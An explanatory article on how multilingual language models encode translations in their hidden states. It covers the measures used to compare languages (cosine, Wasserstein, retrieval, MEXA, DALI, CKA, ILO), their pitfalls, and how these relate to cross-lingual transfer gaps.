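# How Multilingual Language Models Represent the Same Content in Different Languages, and What That Means for Transfer

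## What are hidden states, and what does it mean for them to differ by language?

A multilingual language model is a single neural network trained on text in many languages. It uses the same parameters for every language, and as it turns input text into a prediction, it computes long lists of numbers called hidden states. A sentence and its translation produce different hidden states. Since about 2019, researchers have studied how large these differences are and whether they matter, largely because the same model often answers a question correctly in English but wrongly in Swahili or Burmese.

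### One sentence and its translation

*The Belebele Benchmark* (Bandarkar, Liang and colleagues, 2023) shows the same short passage in several languages. The English version opens "Insects were the first animals to take to the air," and the Portuguese version opens "Insetos foram os primeiros animais a irem para o ar." Sentences that are translations of each other, like these, are called parallel sentences.

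Before a model can process either version, a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are pieces from a fixed list. It mostly keeps common words whole and splits rare ones into fragments. The two versions may have different numbers of tokens, and in some languages the fragments are small and numerous. *DEPART* (Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues, 2026) uses the number of tokens per word, called fertility, as one feature that might explain why models do worse in some languages.

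Each token then receives an embedding, a vector that the model looks up in a table. The embedding ignores context, so "air" starts out with the same vector here as in "air conditioning". The embeddings pass through a stack of layers. Within a layer, a step called attention adds information from other tokens' vectors to each token's vector, and a small network then transforms each vector separately. A hidden state is the vector that a layer outputs for one token. After a few layers, the hidden state at "air" also contains some information about the insects and the verb.

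Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, has 16 layers, and each of its hidden states is a list of 2,048 numbers. If the English sentence is twelve tokens long, each layer produces a table with twelve rows and 2,048 columns, and all the layers together produce nearly 400,000 numbers. The model then multiplies the last layer's hidden state by a matrix with one row per vocabulary entry, which gives every possible token a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. A good model puts much of its probability on "air" if the English text stops after "take to the", and it should favor "ar" if the Portuguese text stops after "para o".

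Some difference between the languages is unavoidable. The embeddings differ because the tokens differ, and the last hidden states differ because they must lead to different words. Neither reason applies to the middle layers. Chang, Tu and Bergen (2022) note in *The Geometry of Multilingual Language Model Representations* that the languages resemble each other most in XLM-R's middle layers, which are furthest from both the input and the prediction.

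### Encoders, decoders and pooling

XLM-R is an encoder model trained to fill in missing tokens in text from 100 languages. The clues to a missing token can come before or after it, so attention in an encoder runs in both directions. The base version has twelve layers, and each hidden state has 768 numbers.

Llama, Qwen (from Alibaba) and Gemma (from Google) are decoder models. They learn to predict the next token, and each token can attend only to itself and the tokens before it. The hidden state at "Insects" therefore can't reflect the word "air", which comes later in the sentence. Only the final token's hidden state can draw on the whole sentence.

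Much of the early work on multilingual hidden states used encoders, but the models people now chat with are decoders, so results from one kind need to be checked in the other. In an encoder, the last layer's output is an obvious place to compare languages. Liu and Niehues (2025) point out in *Middle-Layer Representation Alignment for Cross-Lingual Transfer in Fine-Tuned LLMs* that a decoder has no clean boundary between processing the input and generating the output, which makes it less obvious which layer to search for a common representation, or where to try to create one.

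Whatever the model, the twelve rows for an English sentence cannot simply go side by side with fourteen rows for its translation. Researchers usually squeeze each table into one vector first, a step known as pooling. The common choice is mean pooling, the plain average of the token vectors at one layer:

$$\bar{h}_\ell = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_{\ell,t}$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens and $h_{\ell,t}$ is the hidden state of token $t$ at layer $\ell$. *LinguaMap* (2026) uses this average to compare English prompts with their translations, which can have quite different token counts.

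Instead of the mean, some studies of multilingual BERT, an older encoder, summarize a sentence with the hidden state of a special token that the model puts at the start of every text. *On the Language Neutrality of Pre-trained Multilingual Representations* (Libovický, Rosa and Fraser, 2020) compared the two methods. A sentence's closest match in another language was its own translation 63.9% of the time with the special token and 77.6% with the mean. For decoders, *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance* (Lim, Aji and Cohn, 2025) uses the last token of the prompt, because the model starts its answer right after it.

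The choice of which tokens' hidden states to use probably affects the results. A mean over all tokens gives weight to small words such as "os" and "para", which appear in a large share of Portuguese sentences and in no English ones, so it is likely to reflect the language strongly. The hidden state at the last token of a multiple-choice prompt reflects the coming answer more and the text as a whole less.

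### Two things "different" can mean

Suppose each hidden state had only two numbers. In English, the insect sentence is at (0, 1) and a sentence about taxes is at (0, 5). In Portuguese, the insect sentence is at (10, 1) and the tax sentence is at (10, 5). The first number alone distinguishes the languages, but the two sentences are arranged the same way within each language. Subtracting 10 from the first number of each Portuguese vector gives the vector of its English translation.

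If the Portuguese insect sentence is instead at (0, 5) and the tax sentence at (0, 1), the two languages occupy the same set of points, but each sentence shares its point with one that isn't its translation. Shifting all the Portuguese points by the same amount can't fix that.

Hidden states can differ by language in two ways. First, their distributions can differ, so that one language's hidden states occupy a different region from another's. Distribution distance measures this and requires text in each language but no translations. Second, a sentence's hidden state may not be close to that of its translation. Cross-lingual alignment is the degree to which translations have more similar hidden states than unrelated sentences do. One measure of it is retrieval accuracy, the share of sentences whose nearest neighbour in the other language is their own translation. People use "closer to English"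 in both senses, which causes a lot of confusion.

Real hidden states differ in both ways at once. Libovický and colleagues start from the hypothesis that a sentence vector is a sum,

$$h = h_{\text{language}} + h_{\text{meaning}}$$

in which the first term is about the same for every sentence in a language. If so, averaging many sentences should wash out the meanings and leave the language mean, which one can then subtract. They tested this on XLM-R. Before the subtraction, a simple classifier could name the language of a sentence, out of 73, with 95.0% accuracy. Yet in a set of 3,000 sentences the nearest neighbour was the right translation 88.3% of the time, on average over 30 pairings of six languages. The vectors carried an unmistakable language signal, and the translations were mostly findable anyway. Subtracting the means brought the classifier down to 84.6% and raised retrieval to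 92.3%.

So a constant shift explained only part of the difference between languages. When Libovický and colleagues instead fitted a linear map from each language to English, using at most a few thousand translated sentences, retrieval reached 99.6%. The hidden states evidently held most of the same content in each language, arranged slightly differently. However, all six languages were widely used, and retrieval would probably be less accurate for Zulu.

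Martins and Dunn (2026), in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, ran 400,000 sentences from the European Parliament, each in Portuguese, Spanish and French, through Llama 3.2 1B. They averaged the hidden states of each language to find its centre, then checked which centre each sentence was closest to. At the first, eighth and sixteenth layers, 98 to 99% of sentences were closest to the centre of their own language. Martins and Dunn conclude that language outweighs content at every layer. Their results show that the languages are clearly separated, at least for this small model and these three related languages. But the test cannot settle whether language outweighs content, because in the first toy example every sentence is also nearest the centre of its own language, even though the translations match perfectly.

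To see how much hidden states reflect content, one has to compare their similarity for translations with their similarity for unrelated sentences. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) does this for decoder models by subtracting the average similarity for unrelated sentences from the average for translations. The difference is largest in the middle layers.

### Parallel text and the tests built on it

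Parallel text matters even for measuring the shift. If the English mean came from news articles and the Zulu mean from a Bible translation, the difference between them would mix up language and topic. *ReCoVeR the Target Language* (2025), a paper on steering, avoids this by averaging each language's hidden states over the same translated texts. It then subtracts the average over all the languages, which represents the shared content, and what remains should be specific to each language. The average difference between two languages at one layer is called a language vector.

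Such text usually comes from FLORES-200, which contains 3,001 sentences from English-language Wikimedia projects that professionals translated into some 200 languages for *No Language Left Behind* (2022). *Languages Still Left Behind* (2025) reports that later researchers found systematic problems in the versions for four African languages and proposed corrections. Using FLORES-200 sentences in 35 languages, Liu and Niehues found that retrieval accuracy averaged below 50% in Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and was less than half that average for low-resource languages. So in decoder models of this size, the difference in content can be large.

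Belebele, the source of the insect sentence, is a reading test of 900 multiple-choice questions about passages from FLORES-200, with the same questions in 122 language variants. Multilingual MMLU is a human translation, into more than a dozen languages, of an English exam that tests knowledge and problem solving across many subjects. MASSIVE (FitzGerald, Hench and colleagues, 2022) contains requests to a virtual assistant in 51 languages. It tests slot filling, which means picking out the pieces of a request that the assistant needs, such as the place name "new york" in "what is the temperature in new york".

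### Transfer and the performance gap

In cross-lingual transfer, a model uses knowledge or skills in one language that it learned mainly in another. For example, Liu and Niehues trained Llama 3 on MASSIVE's slot-filling task in Arabic, Chinese, English, Russian and Spanish, then tested it in fifteen other languages in which it had seen no examples of the task. They measured F1, which runs to 100 and penalises both missed and spurious slots. The model scored 76.6 in the five training languages and 60.2 in the other fifteen, so much of the skill transferred, though with a large loss.

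Lim and colleagues apply the term "transfer" to knowledge that a model picked up in its general training. They measure it as the share of questions the model answers correctly in one language that it also answers correctly in another. If it gets 80 questions right in English and 60 of those right in Swahili, transfer from English to Swahili is 0.75. This measure somewhat overstates transfer, since on a four-option test a model that understood no Swahili would still get about a quarter of those 80 questions right by luck.

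The performance gap is the difference between a model's scores on the same task in two languages, nearly always English and something else. In *DeepSEA*, Han, Mishra and colleagues (2026) gave models the same grade-school maths problems in English and twelve Southeast Asian languages. Qwen2.5-7B solved 93.2% of them in English, 78.3% in four high-resource languages and 36.2% in eight low-resource ones, including Burmese, Khmer and Javanese. Han and colleagues told the models to reason in the language of the problem, so the drop reflects difficulty reasoning in that language as well as difficulty understanding the question. Google's Gemini-3.7-Flash fell only from 99.2% in English to 96.4% in the low-resource group.

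Outside researchers can inspect the hidden states of open models such as Qwen and Llama, but not Gemini's. Most of what researchers know about the internal differences therefore comes from models in which the gap is wide, often ones with only a few billion parameters.

The gap is not disappearing everywhere. Gemini-3.7-Flash still lost about six points on question answering in the low-resource languages. *HealMed* (HealMed Research Team, 2026) tested 14 models on medical questions that bilingual medical experts had checked, and accuracy was lower than in English by an average of 5.9 points in Thai, 15.4 in Swahili and 28.9 in Zulu. The experts' corrections to the machine translations changed Zulu scores by an average of 5.8 points, and could raise or lower them, so part of any measured gap may come from the translation.

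Still, the pattern is too regular to be an accident of translation or of one model. Uppadhyay and colleagues collected scores for seven open models in 63 languages and found that the models largely agree on which languages are hard. The average score rose at every step from the languages with the least digital text and data (0.42) to those with the most (0.70).

### Why English is the reference

English is the usual baseline partly because even multilingual models learn from text that is heavily English, as Veitsman, Liu and Schütze (2026) note in *Why Better Cross-Lingual Alignment Fails for Better Cross-Lingual Transfer*. The English score is therefore usually the best available estimate of what a model can do when language is no obstacle. Many of the tests also began in English, including FLORES-200, Belebele, MMLU and MASSIVE. Developers use the same baseline. Anthropic's *Multilingual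 support* page lists the results of its current Claude models on Global-MMLU, a version of MMLU in 42 languages, as percentages of each model's own English score. Models can do better in English even when a test was first written in another language. On science questions that originated in Indonesian, Qwen2.5-7B scored 68.2% in English and 61.3% in the group of high-resource languages that includes Indonesian.

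A second reason is that many models seem to represent text in a form close to English in their middle layers, whatever language the input is in.

The convention lumps together two losses, the one from leaving English at all and the one from moving to a language with little data. *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (2026) defines the gap as the quality lost when the same content and question come in a language other than English, and adds Portuguese as a second baseline to separate the two losses. English may also not be the right centre for every model, since developers train some, including Qwen, on a great deal of Chinese.

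### Would removing the differences help?

Liu and Niehues, as well as Uppadhyay and colleagues, report that models tend to score better in languages whose hidden states resemble those of English. A natural next step is to push the hidden states of Swahili towards those of English, which should give Swahili users more of what the model learned in English.

The plan assumes that the difference in hidden states causes the poor performance. But a lack of training text could cause both, in which case moving the hidden states would not fix the underlying problem. The kind of difference also matters. Adding a language vector moves all of a language's hidden states in the same direction, which can correct a shift, as in the first toy example, but does nothing for sentences whose nearest neighbors in the other language have the wrong meaning. Training on parallel sentences can in principle fix this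 second problem, at the risk of disturbing something else the model needs. Veitsman and colleagues report that explicit alignment can greatly improve measures of similarity between languages without reliably improving performance on actual tasks, and that it makes performance worse on some tasks.

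## How are the differences between languages measured?

A model's French hidden states can look very close to its English ones by one measure and far away by another. One reason is that some measures use translations, while distribution distances don't.

Measures also differ in their invariances, the changes to the hidden states that don't affect the score. For example, adding one fixed vector to every French hidden state doesn't change a shift-invariant score. Such a score is useful for checking whether the content matches, but can mislead about whether the two languages occupy the same region of the hidden space.

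### Cosine similarity and anisotropy

The default choice is cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between two vectors $u$ and $v$:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Stretching either vector or rotating both together doesn't change it, but adding the same vector to both does, often greatly. For example, the vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) have cosine 0. Changing the last number of each to 10 raises the cosine to 0.99, although the numbers in which they differ stay the same.

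Real hidden states resemble the second pair because they lie in a narrow cone around a shared direction, a property called anisotropy. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, ran parallel sentences in ten languages through 21 decoder models and measured the cosine between random pairs of hidden states. At the layers where the languages overlapped most, the average cosine ranged from 0.86 to 0.99. *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) likewise reports averages above 0.90 for unrelated questions in several Qwen models.

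A cosine of 0.95 between an English sentence and its Thai translation may mean nothing, because unrelated sentences can also have high cosines. High baselines also make before-and-after comparisons difficult. In XLM-R, Spanish and English translations already had a cosine of about 0.98 before Veitsman and colleagues did any alignment training, which left little room for improvement. The baseline also varies by language. *MEXA* (Kargaran, Modarressi and colleagues, 2024) reports cosines with English for 116 languages in Gemma 1 7B, for both translations and unrelated sentences. The two were correlated at 0.92 across languages, so languages with high cosines for translations mostly had high cosines for unrelated sentences too.

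The obvious repair is to subtract the baseline. *Can Embedding Similarity Predict Cross-Lingual Transfer?* (2026), a study of African languages, uses a "cosine gap", the average cosine of $N$ translation pairs minus the average over all $N^2$ pairings of a source sentence $s_i$ with a target sentence $t_j$:

$$\text{gap}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \cos(s_i,t_i)-\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i,j}\cos(s_i,t_j)$$

A gap of 0.03 means something different in a model whose baseline is 0.60 than in one whose baseline is 0.95, so some researchers also divide by $1-b$, the distance from the baseline $b$ to the maximum cosine of 1. A raw cosine of 0.95 then becomes 0.5 with a baseline of 0.90 and 0.875 with a baseline of 0.60.

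Mean pooling brings in a second distortion, this one from sentence length. Mitra and Kumar (2026), in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, model each token's hidden state as a shared vector $c$ plus random noise of size $\sigma$ in each of $d$ dimensions. Averaging over $n$ tokens keeps $c$ intact and shrinks the noise by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$, so longer sentences end up closer to $c$ and hence closer to each other. For two unrelated sentences of $m$ and $n$ tokens, the expected cosine is about

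$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\rho/m}\,\sqrt{1+\rho/n}},\qquad \rho=\frac{\sigma^2 d}{\|c\|^2}$$

In their simulation $d$ is 4,096, $\sigma$ is 1 and $c$ has length 10, which makes $\rho$ about 41. Two random sequences of 100 tokens then have an expected cosine of 0.71. If one of them has only 30 tokens, the figure drops to 0.55. There is no content in either sequence. By the same formula, a language whose sentences the tokenizer cuts into more pieces gets a higher cosine with English for no good reason. (The effect disappears at both extremes, when the shared vector is so large that every cosine is near 1 and when there is no shared vector.)

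In Mistral-7B, a decoder model, the ratio between the two sentences' token counts accounted for 23% of the variance in cosine similarity across 442 English–French pairs and 33% across 428 English–German pairs. Some of this may reflect real differences in similarity, since translations of similar length are probably more literal. But Mitra and Kumar make a good case against comparing mean-pooled cosines across languages without checking the lengths.

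### Distances between whole languages

The simplest way to compare whole languages is to take the distance between the means of their hidden states, $\|\mu_A-\mu_B\|$. This distance stays the same if both languages are shifted or rotated together, but it grows with the overall size of the hidden states. That size differs from layer to layer, so a distance of 5 at layer 3 isn't comparable to a distance of 5 at layer 20. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* instead uses the cosine between the two means, which doesn't depend on their size but is again affected by anisotropy.

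Neither version depends on how a language's hidden states scatter around their mean. Chang and colleagues measure the scatter alone. For each language they compute the covariance matrix $K$, which records how much the hidden states vary in each direction, and define

$$d(K_A,K_B)=\sqrt{\sum_i \log^2\lambda_i}$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of $K_A^{-1}K_B$. If the two languages vary equally in every direction, all the eigenvalues are 1 and the distance is 0. Applying the same invertible linear map to both languages doesn't change it. The number has no natural unit, so Chang and colleagues translate it into one by rotating or stretching a language's own cloud until it has moved the same distance from where it started. Spanish and Chinese in the eighth layer of XLM-R were about as far apart as a cloud and a copy of itself that someone had rotated by two degrees, or stretched or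 squeezed by a factor of 1.53 along each axis. This ignores the distance between the means by design.

Distribution distance proper covers both position and scatter. The Wasserstein distance is the least total effort needed to move one cloud of points onto the other. With $n$ hidden states from each language, the 1-Wasserstein distance is

$$W_1(A,B)=\min_{\pi}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|a_i-b_{\pi(i)}\|$$

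where $\pi$ runs over all ways of pairing the points of $A$ one-to-one with those of $B$. The 2-Wasserstein distance squares each distance before averaging and takes the square root at the end. It is zero only when the distributions coincide, it is the same in both directions, and it obeys the triangle inequality, all of which *Pretrained Multilingual Transformers Reveal Quantitative Distance Between Human Languages* (2026) relies on when it turns a model's attention patterns into a map of distances between languages. *Hidden States Know Where Reasoning Diverges* (2026), which isn't about languages but about finding mistakes in a model's reasoning, prefers the 1-Wasserstein distance to a comparison of means because mistakes changed the shape of the distribution as well as its centre.

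On attention patterns the calculation is easy, since the points lie along a line. In thousands of dimensions it is expensive, and a common shortcut is to treat each cloud as a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. The result is the Fréchet distance:

$$d_F^2=\|\mu_A-\mu_B\|^2+\operatorname{tr}\!\left(\Sigma_A+\Sigma_B-2\left(\Sigma_A^{1/2}\Sigma_B\,\Sigma_A^{1/2}\right)^{1/2}\right)$$

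The first term is the squared distance between the means, and the second compares the spread around them. Shifting or rotating the hidden states of both languages together changes neither this distance nor the Wasserstein distance, but multiplying all hidden states by 2 doubles both. Small samples are also a problem. Two random halves of the same English corpus will have a distance above zero because no two samples are identical, so a distance between English and Zulu should be reported with the distance between the two English halves.

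### Two toy cases

None of these distances uses translations, and the consequences are easiest to see with two sentences and three numbers per hidden state.

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| English sentences 1 and 2 | (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) | (10, 1, 0), (10, 0, 1) |
| French translations of 1 and 2 | (1, 0, 3), (0, 1, 3) | (10, 0, 1), (10, 1, 0) |
| Distance between language means | 3 | 0 |
| Wasserstein distance | 3 | 0 |
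| Cosine between translations | 0.32 | 0.99 |
| Cosine between an English sentence and the wrong French one | 0 | 1 |
| Retrieval accuracy | 100% | 0% |

In Case A, the clouds lie 3 apart and translations have a low cosine similarity, so the languages look very different by the simple measures. But each sentence's nearest neighbour in the other language is its translation. The third number in each vector only marks the language, and subtracting each language's mean gives every sentence exactly the same vector as its translation.

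In Case B, English and French use the same two points but with the meanings swapped, so every nearest neighbour is wrong. The distribution distance is still zero because the points are the same, and translations have a cosine of 0.99, which many people would report as near-perfect agreement. Subtracting the means changes nothing, since they are already equal. The cosine gap does show the problem, because it is slightly negative (−0.005, compared with 0.16 in Case A).

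Matching distributions is therefore a different goal from matching content. A method that only minimises distribution distance could turn something like Case A into something like Case B and fully meet its objective.

### Weak and strong alignment

*LAReQA* (Roy, Constant et al., 2020) introduced the terms weak and strong alignment. Alignment is weak if, for any item in one language, the nearest item in the other language has the same meaning. It is strong if every matching item is closer than every non-matching item, whatever language each is in. The terms were meant for search, where a Thai speaker might want to know whether a library has private meeting rooms and the answer might be in an Arabic review. With only weak alignment, a search engine could find the right review among the Arabic ones but might still rank irrelevant Thai reviews above it, a problem the paper calls same-language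 bias.

Later authors kept the words and changed the tests. For Hämmerl, Libovický and Fraser (2024), in *Understanding Cross-Lingual Alignment*, weak alignment holds for a pair of translations $(u_i,v_i)$ if

$$\cos(u_i,v_i)>\max_{j\neq i}\cos(u_i,v_j)$$

and their formula for strong alignment replaces $v_j$ with $u_j$, so that the translation must beat every other sentence in the *same* language. *Exploring the Relationship between Alignment and Cross-lingual Transfer in Multilingual Transformers* (2023) instead puts the sentences or words of both languages into one pool and checks whether the nearest neighbour is the translation. That is easier to satisfy than Roy and colleagues' version, in which one English question may have ten matching answers in ten languages and all ten must beat every wrong one. So when two papers report "strong alignment", it is worth checking that they mean the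 same thing.

The result of the test for strong alignment also depends on which language the comparison starts from. In Case A, the first English sentence passes because it has cosine 0.32 with its French translation and 0 with the other English sentence. The French translation fails because it has cosine 0.32 with the English sentence and 0.9 with the other French sentence. The large third number makes the vectors of all French sentences similar.

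That failure clearly matters for search in a mixed pool, but it need not matter for a classifier. If a classifier trained on the English vectors in Case A learns to tell sentence 1 from sentence 2 by comparing the first two numbers, it will work perfectly on French. Hämmerl and colleagues generalize this point into a second view of alignment, in which languages are aligned if a classifier trained in one can pick out the relevant pattern in the other. This requires only some projection of the hidden states in which the features for the task outweigh the features for the language. Strong alignment guarantees that such a projection exists, but the projection can exist without strong alignment. Hämmerl and colleagues suspect that full strong alignment may be impossible without removing information about individual languages that the model needs.

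### Retrieval accuracy, hubness and MEXA

Retrieval accuracy is the share of sentences that pass the test for weak alignment. The test uses only the order of the cosines, so raising them all by the same amount has no effect. This makes retrieval accuracy far more robust to anisotropy than raw cosine. But accuracy depends on the size of the candidate pool. Random guessing is right 1% of the time with 100 candidates and about 0.03% of the time with 3,000, and a larger pool also has more wrong candidates that closely resemble the right one.

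Retrieval has a weakness of its own, called hubness. In high-dimensional data, a few points tend to be the nearest neighbours of a great many others. Hämmerl and colleagues note that anisotropy may make this worse. Suppose three English sentences have these cosines with three French ones:

| | French 1 | French 2 | French 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English 1 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| English 2 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
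| English 3 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.95 |

French 2 is a hub because it is the nearest neighbour of all three English sentences. Retrieval from English to French is therefore correct for only one sentence in three, or 33%. From French to English, each sentence's nearest neighbour is its translation, so accuracy is 100%. A paper that reports only one direction could give either figure.

A standard correction is cross-domain similarity local scaling, or CSLS, which penalises vectors that are close to everything:

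$$\text{CSLS}(u,v)=2\cos(u,v)-r(u)-r(v)$$

Here $r(u)$ is the average cosine between $u$ and its $k$ nearest neighbours in the other language, and $r(v)$ is defined the same way for $v$. With $k=3$, $r$ is 0.963 for French 2 and 0.92 for French 1. English 1 then scores 0.043 with French 1 and only 0.020 with French 2, so it is matched correctly with French 1. CSLS also corrects the match for English 3.

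The MEXA score builds both directions into one number. Kargaran and colleagues take $n$ English sentences and their translations, compute the table of cosines $c_{ij}$ at a given layer, and count a pair only if its cosine is the largest in both its row and its column:

$$\text{MEXA}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\!\left(c_{ii}>\max_{j\neq i}\{c_{ij},c_{ji}\}\right)$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}(\cdot)$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A single hub can lower the score a lot. In the table above, every French sentence's nearest neighbor is its translation, but only the middle pair counts, so MEXA is 0.33. Kargaran and colleagues argue that MEXA avoids hubness because the cosine values don't enter the score directly, but that claim seems too strong.

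A model is very unlikely to reach a MEXA score of 0.05 by chance. The test used 100 sentences, and a pair counts only if its entry is larger than the 99 others in its row and the 99 others in its column. If the entries were random, each pair would have a 1/199 chance of counting, so on average half a pair out of 100 would count. The probability that five or more would count, giving a score of at least 0.05, is 0.00016. Taking the best of 32 layers raises this to at most about 0.005. Real sentences aren't random, though, and a name or date that appears in both versions could help a model match them without much understanding of the rest.

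Kargaran and colleagues use MEXA to predict how well a model performs in a language, and the predictions are good. But MEXA gives one score for a whole language, computed on general text, so it doesn't measure whether the model represents a particular exam question similarly in English and Hindi.

### DALI: one question at a time

Ravisankar, Han and colleagues (2026) proposed the Discriminative Alignment Index (DALI) in *Can you map it to English?* for multiple-choice questions that exist in both languages being compared. In their example, the English text is "I am a cat", with the possible endings "Meow!" and "Woof!", and the French text is "Je suis un chat", with "Miaou!" and "Ouaf!".

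They join the text to each ending in turn and take the hidden state of the last token, which gives $e_1,e_2$ in English and $f_1,f_2$ in French. The question gets a DALI of 1 if each matched pair is closer than the mismatched ones,

$$\cos(e_i,f_i)>\cos(e_i,f_j)\quad\text{for all } i\neq j,$$

and 0 otherwise. So the English cat that meows must be closer to the French cat that meows than to the one that barks, and the same for the barking cats.

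With so few comparisons, false positives are common. If the cosines were random, a question with two endings would pass one time in four. With four options, as in Belebele, only one in 256 would. Ravisankar and colleagues therefore added a strict version, which also requires each matched pair to be closer than any two different endings in the same language:

$$\cos(e_i,f_i)>\max\{\cos(e_i,e_j),\ \cos(f_i,f_j)\}\quad\text{for all } i\neq j$$

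DALI and strict DALI can give very different results. On the Hindi version of a story-completion test, 92.9% of questions passed DALI at layer 14 and only 64.9% passed strict DALI. One question that passed DALI but not strict DALI is about Caroline, a medical student who fails a test by one point and keeps studying hard. The model must choose between "But she gave up" and "Later, she passed the test".

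Ravisankar and colleagues treat the questions that pass DALI but fail strict DALI as false positives of DALI, and some no doubt are. But Case A shows that a shift between languages can also cause a failure, even when the content matches perfectly. If its two sentences are treated as two endings, they pass DALI (0.32 against 0) but fail strict DALI, because the two French vectors have a cosine of 0.9 with each other. Strict DALI is also hard to pass in practice, since two versions of a story that differ only in the last few words will have similar hidden states in any language. A low strict score could therefore mean that the model has confused the endings or merely that it keeps Hindi and English apart.

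### CKA, SVCCA and neuron correlation

The measures so far compare English vectors directly with French ones. Another approach is to check whether the sentences relate to one another in the same way in both languages. For example, if the insect sentence is closer to the beetle sentence than to the tax sentence in English, the same should be true in French.

Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, does this for all sentences at once. Take the hidden states of $n$ English sentences and subtract their mean from each. Then tabulate the dot products between all pairs of sentences in an $n\times n$ table $G$. Do the same for the French translations to get a table $H$. The score is

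$$\text{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}G_{ij}H_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}G_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}H_{ij}^2}}$$

which is the cosine between the two tables when one reads each as a single long vector. A score of 1 means that the tables agree up to scale. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed comparing neural networks in this way.

Centring makes CKA invariant to shifting either language, and CKA is also invariant to rotating, reflecting or evenly scaling either one. Kornblith and colleagues wanted these invariances because they were comparing separately trained networks, which need not use the same coordinates. Within one model, however, these changes can matter because the same later layers must process both languages. For example, flipping the sign of every number in every French hidden state leaves CKA unchanged but flips the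 sign of the cosine between each sentence and its translation. With only two sentences, CKA is always 1, so it gives the same score in Case A and Case B.

Older measures are invariant to even more transformations. Canonical correlation analysis, or CCA, finds a direction in the English space and a direction in the French space along which the sentences line up as closely as possible, repeats this for further pairs of directions, and averages the correlations. The result doesn't change under any invertible linear map of either language's hidden states, including maps that stretch some directions and squeeze others. Kornblith and colleagues proved that when the hidden states have at least as many dimensions as there are sentences, any measure with this property gives the same score whatever the hidden states are. Qwen3-8B meets this condition on the widely used FLORES-200 test portion, since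 it has 4,096 dimensions and the test portion has 1,012 sentences.

*SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) avoids this problem by first keeping only the directions that hold most of the variance, then running CCA on those. This works, but the score depends on the cut-off and gives equal weight to a direction that barely passes it and one that holds half the variance.

Mitra and Kumar recommend replacing mean-pooled cosine with CKA, which was almost independent of length on their English–French and English–German pairs. But their average CKA for both language pairs was 0.9997, so close to the maximum of 1 that it could hardly have varied with length or anything else. They also describe CKA as invariant to any invertible linear map, but Kornblith and colleagues and *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) both make clear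 that it is not.

Holmström and colleagues found that average CKA between languages varied little across their 21 models, from 0.58 to 0.73. OPT-6.7B, which was trained almost entirely on English text, scored 0.58, while the heavily multilingual Qwen3-8B scored only 0.63. They attribute this to the representations all pointing in a similar direction, but centring should remove a constant offset. A more likely explanation is that a few directions with very high variance dominate the score.

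A simpler relative of CKA is average neuron-wise correlation, or ANC. A neuron here is a single position in the hidden state. For each of the $d$ positions, one correlates its values on the English sentences with its values on the translations, then averages the absolute correlations:

$$\text{ANC}(X,Y)=\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\left|\operatorname{corr}(X_{:,j},Y_{:,j})\right|$$

Shifting or rescaling any neuron doesn't change ANC, so the common offset has no effect, but rotating one language's representations does change it. ANC separated Holmström and colleagues' models better than CKA did, with scores from 0.34 to 0.68. Because ANC uses the absolute value of each neuron's correlation, a neuron that rises in English exactly when it falls in French counts as perfect agreement.

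### Overlap between neighbourhoods

Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2025), in *High-Dimensional Interlingual Representations of Large Language Models*, measure how thoroughly languages mix. Their interlingual local overlap, or ILO, starts by pooling the hidden states of all languages and finding each point's nearest neighbours. In Holmström and colleagues' version there are five neighbours per point. The bridge score $B$ of a language is the share of its points with at least three other languages among those neighbours. The reachability score $R$ is the share of the other languages that turn up next to any of its points. ILO is their harmonic mean,

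$$\text{ILO}=\frac{2BR}{B+R}$$

averaged over languages, and it runs from 0 for complete separation to 1 for complete mixing.

ILO is calculated without translations, so it belongs with the distribution distances. Languages that overlap completely but have their meanings swapped, as in Case B, could therefore get a high ILO. Still, of the four measures that Holmström and colleagues compared, ILO best tracked how well a skill learned in English carried over. Because ILO uses cosine, they worried that anisotropy would inflate it, so they recomputed it after subtracting the overall mean from every hidden state. The score changed by 0.003 on average. ILO is slow to compute because every point has to be compared with every other.

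Their fourth measure can mislead because it discards dimensions. It keeps the directions that hold 98% of the variance, fits one Gaussian per language in that reduced space, and counts the tokens that fit another language's Gaussian better than their own. In Qwen3-8B, two of the 4,096 dimensions held 98% of the variance at the relevant layer. The measure gave 90% mixing, although a classifier could still identify the language from the discarded dimensions. XGLM-4.5B, a multilingual model from Meta, spreads its variance over more than a thousand directions. It scored 3%, the same as the nearly all-English OPT-6.7B, although XGLM's ILO score was 0.44 and OPT's was 0.15. SVCCA also discards directions by variance, so it could mislead in the same way.

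### Choices of pooling and layer

After choosing a measure, a researcher has to decide which tokens and layers to use. In a decoder, the hidden states of a sentence's first tokens reflect very little of the sentence, but a plain average weights them as heavily as later ones. Kargaran and colleagues therefore weight each token by its position, so the weights in a four-token sentence are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. They also tried using only the last token, which worked well on FLORES-200 but less reliably on Bible verses. They attribute this to models having memorised the Bible. Exact Bible sentences appeared in 92 times as many documents in one large training corpus as FLORES-200 sentences did, so the last hidden state of a verse may mostly reflect the words that come next.

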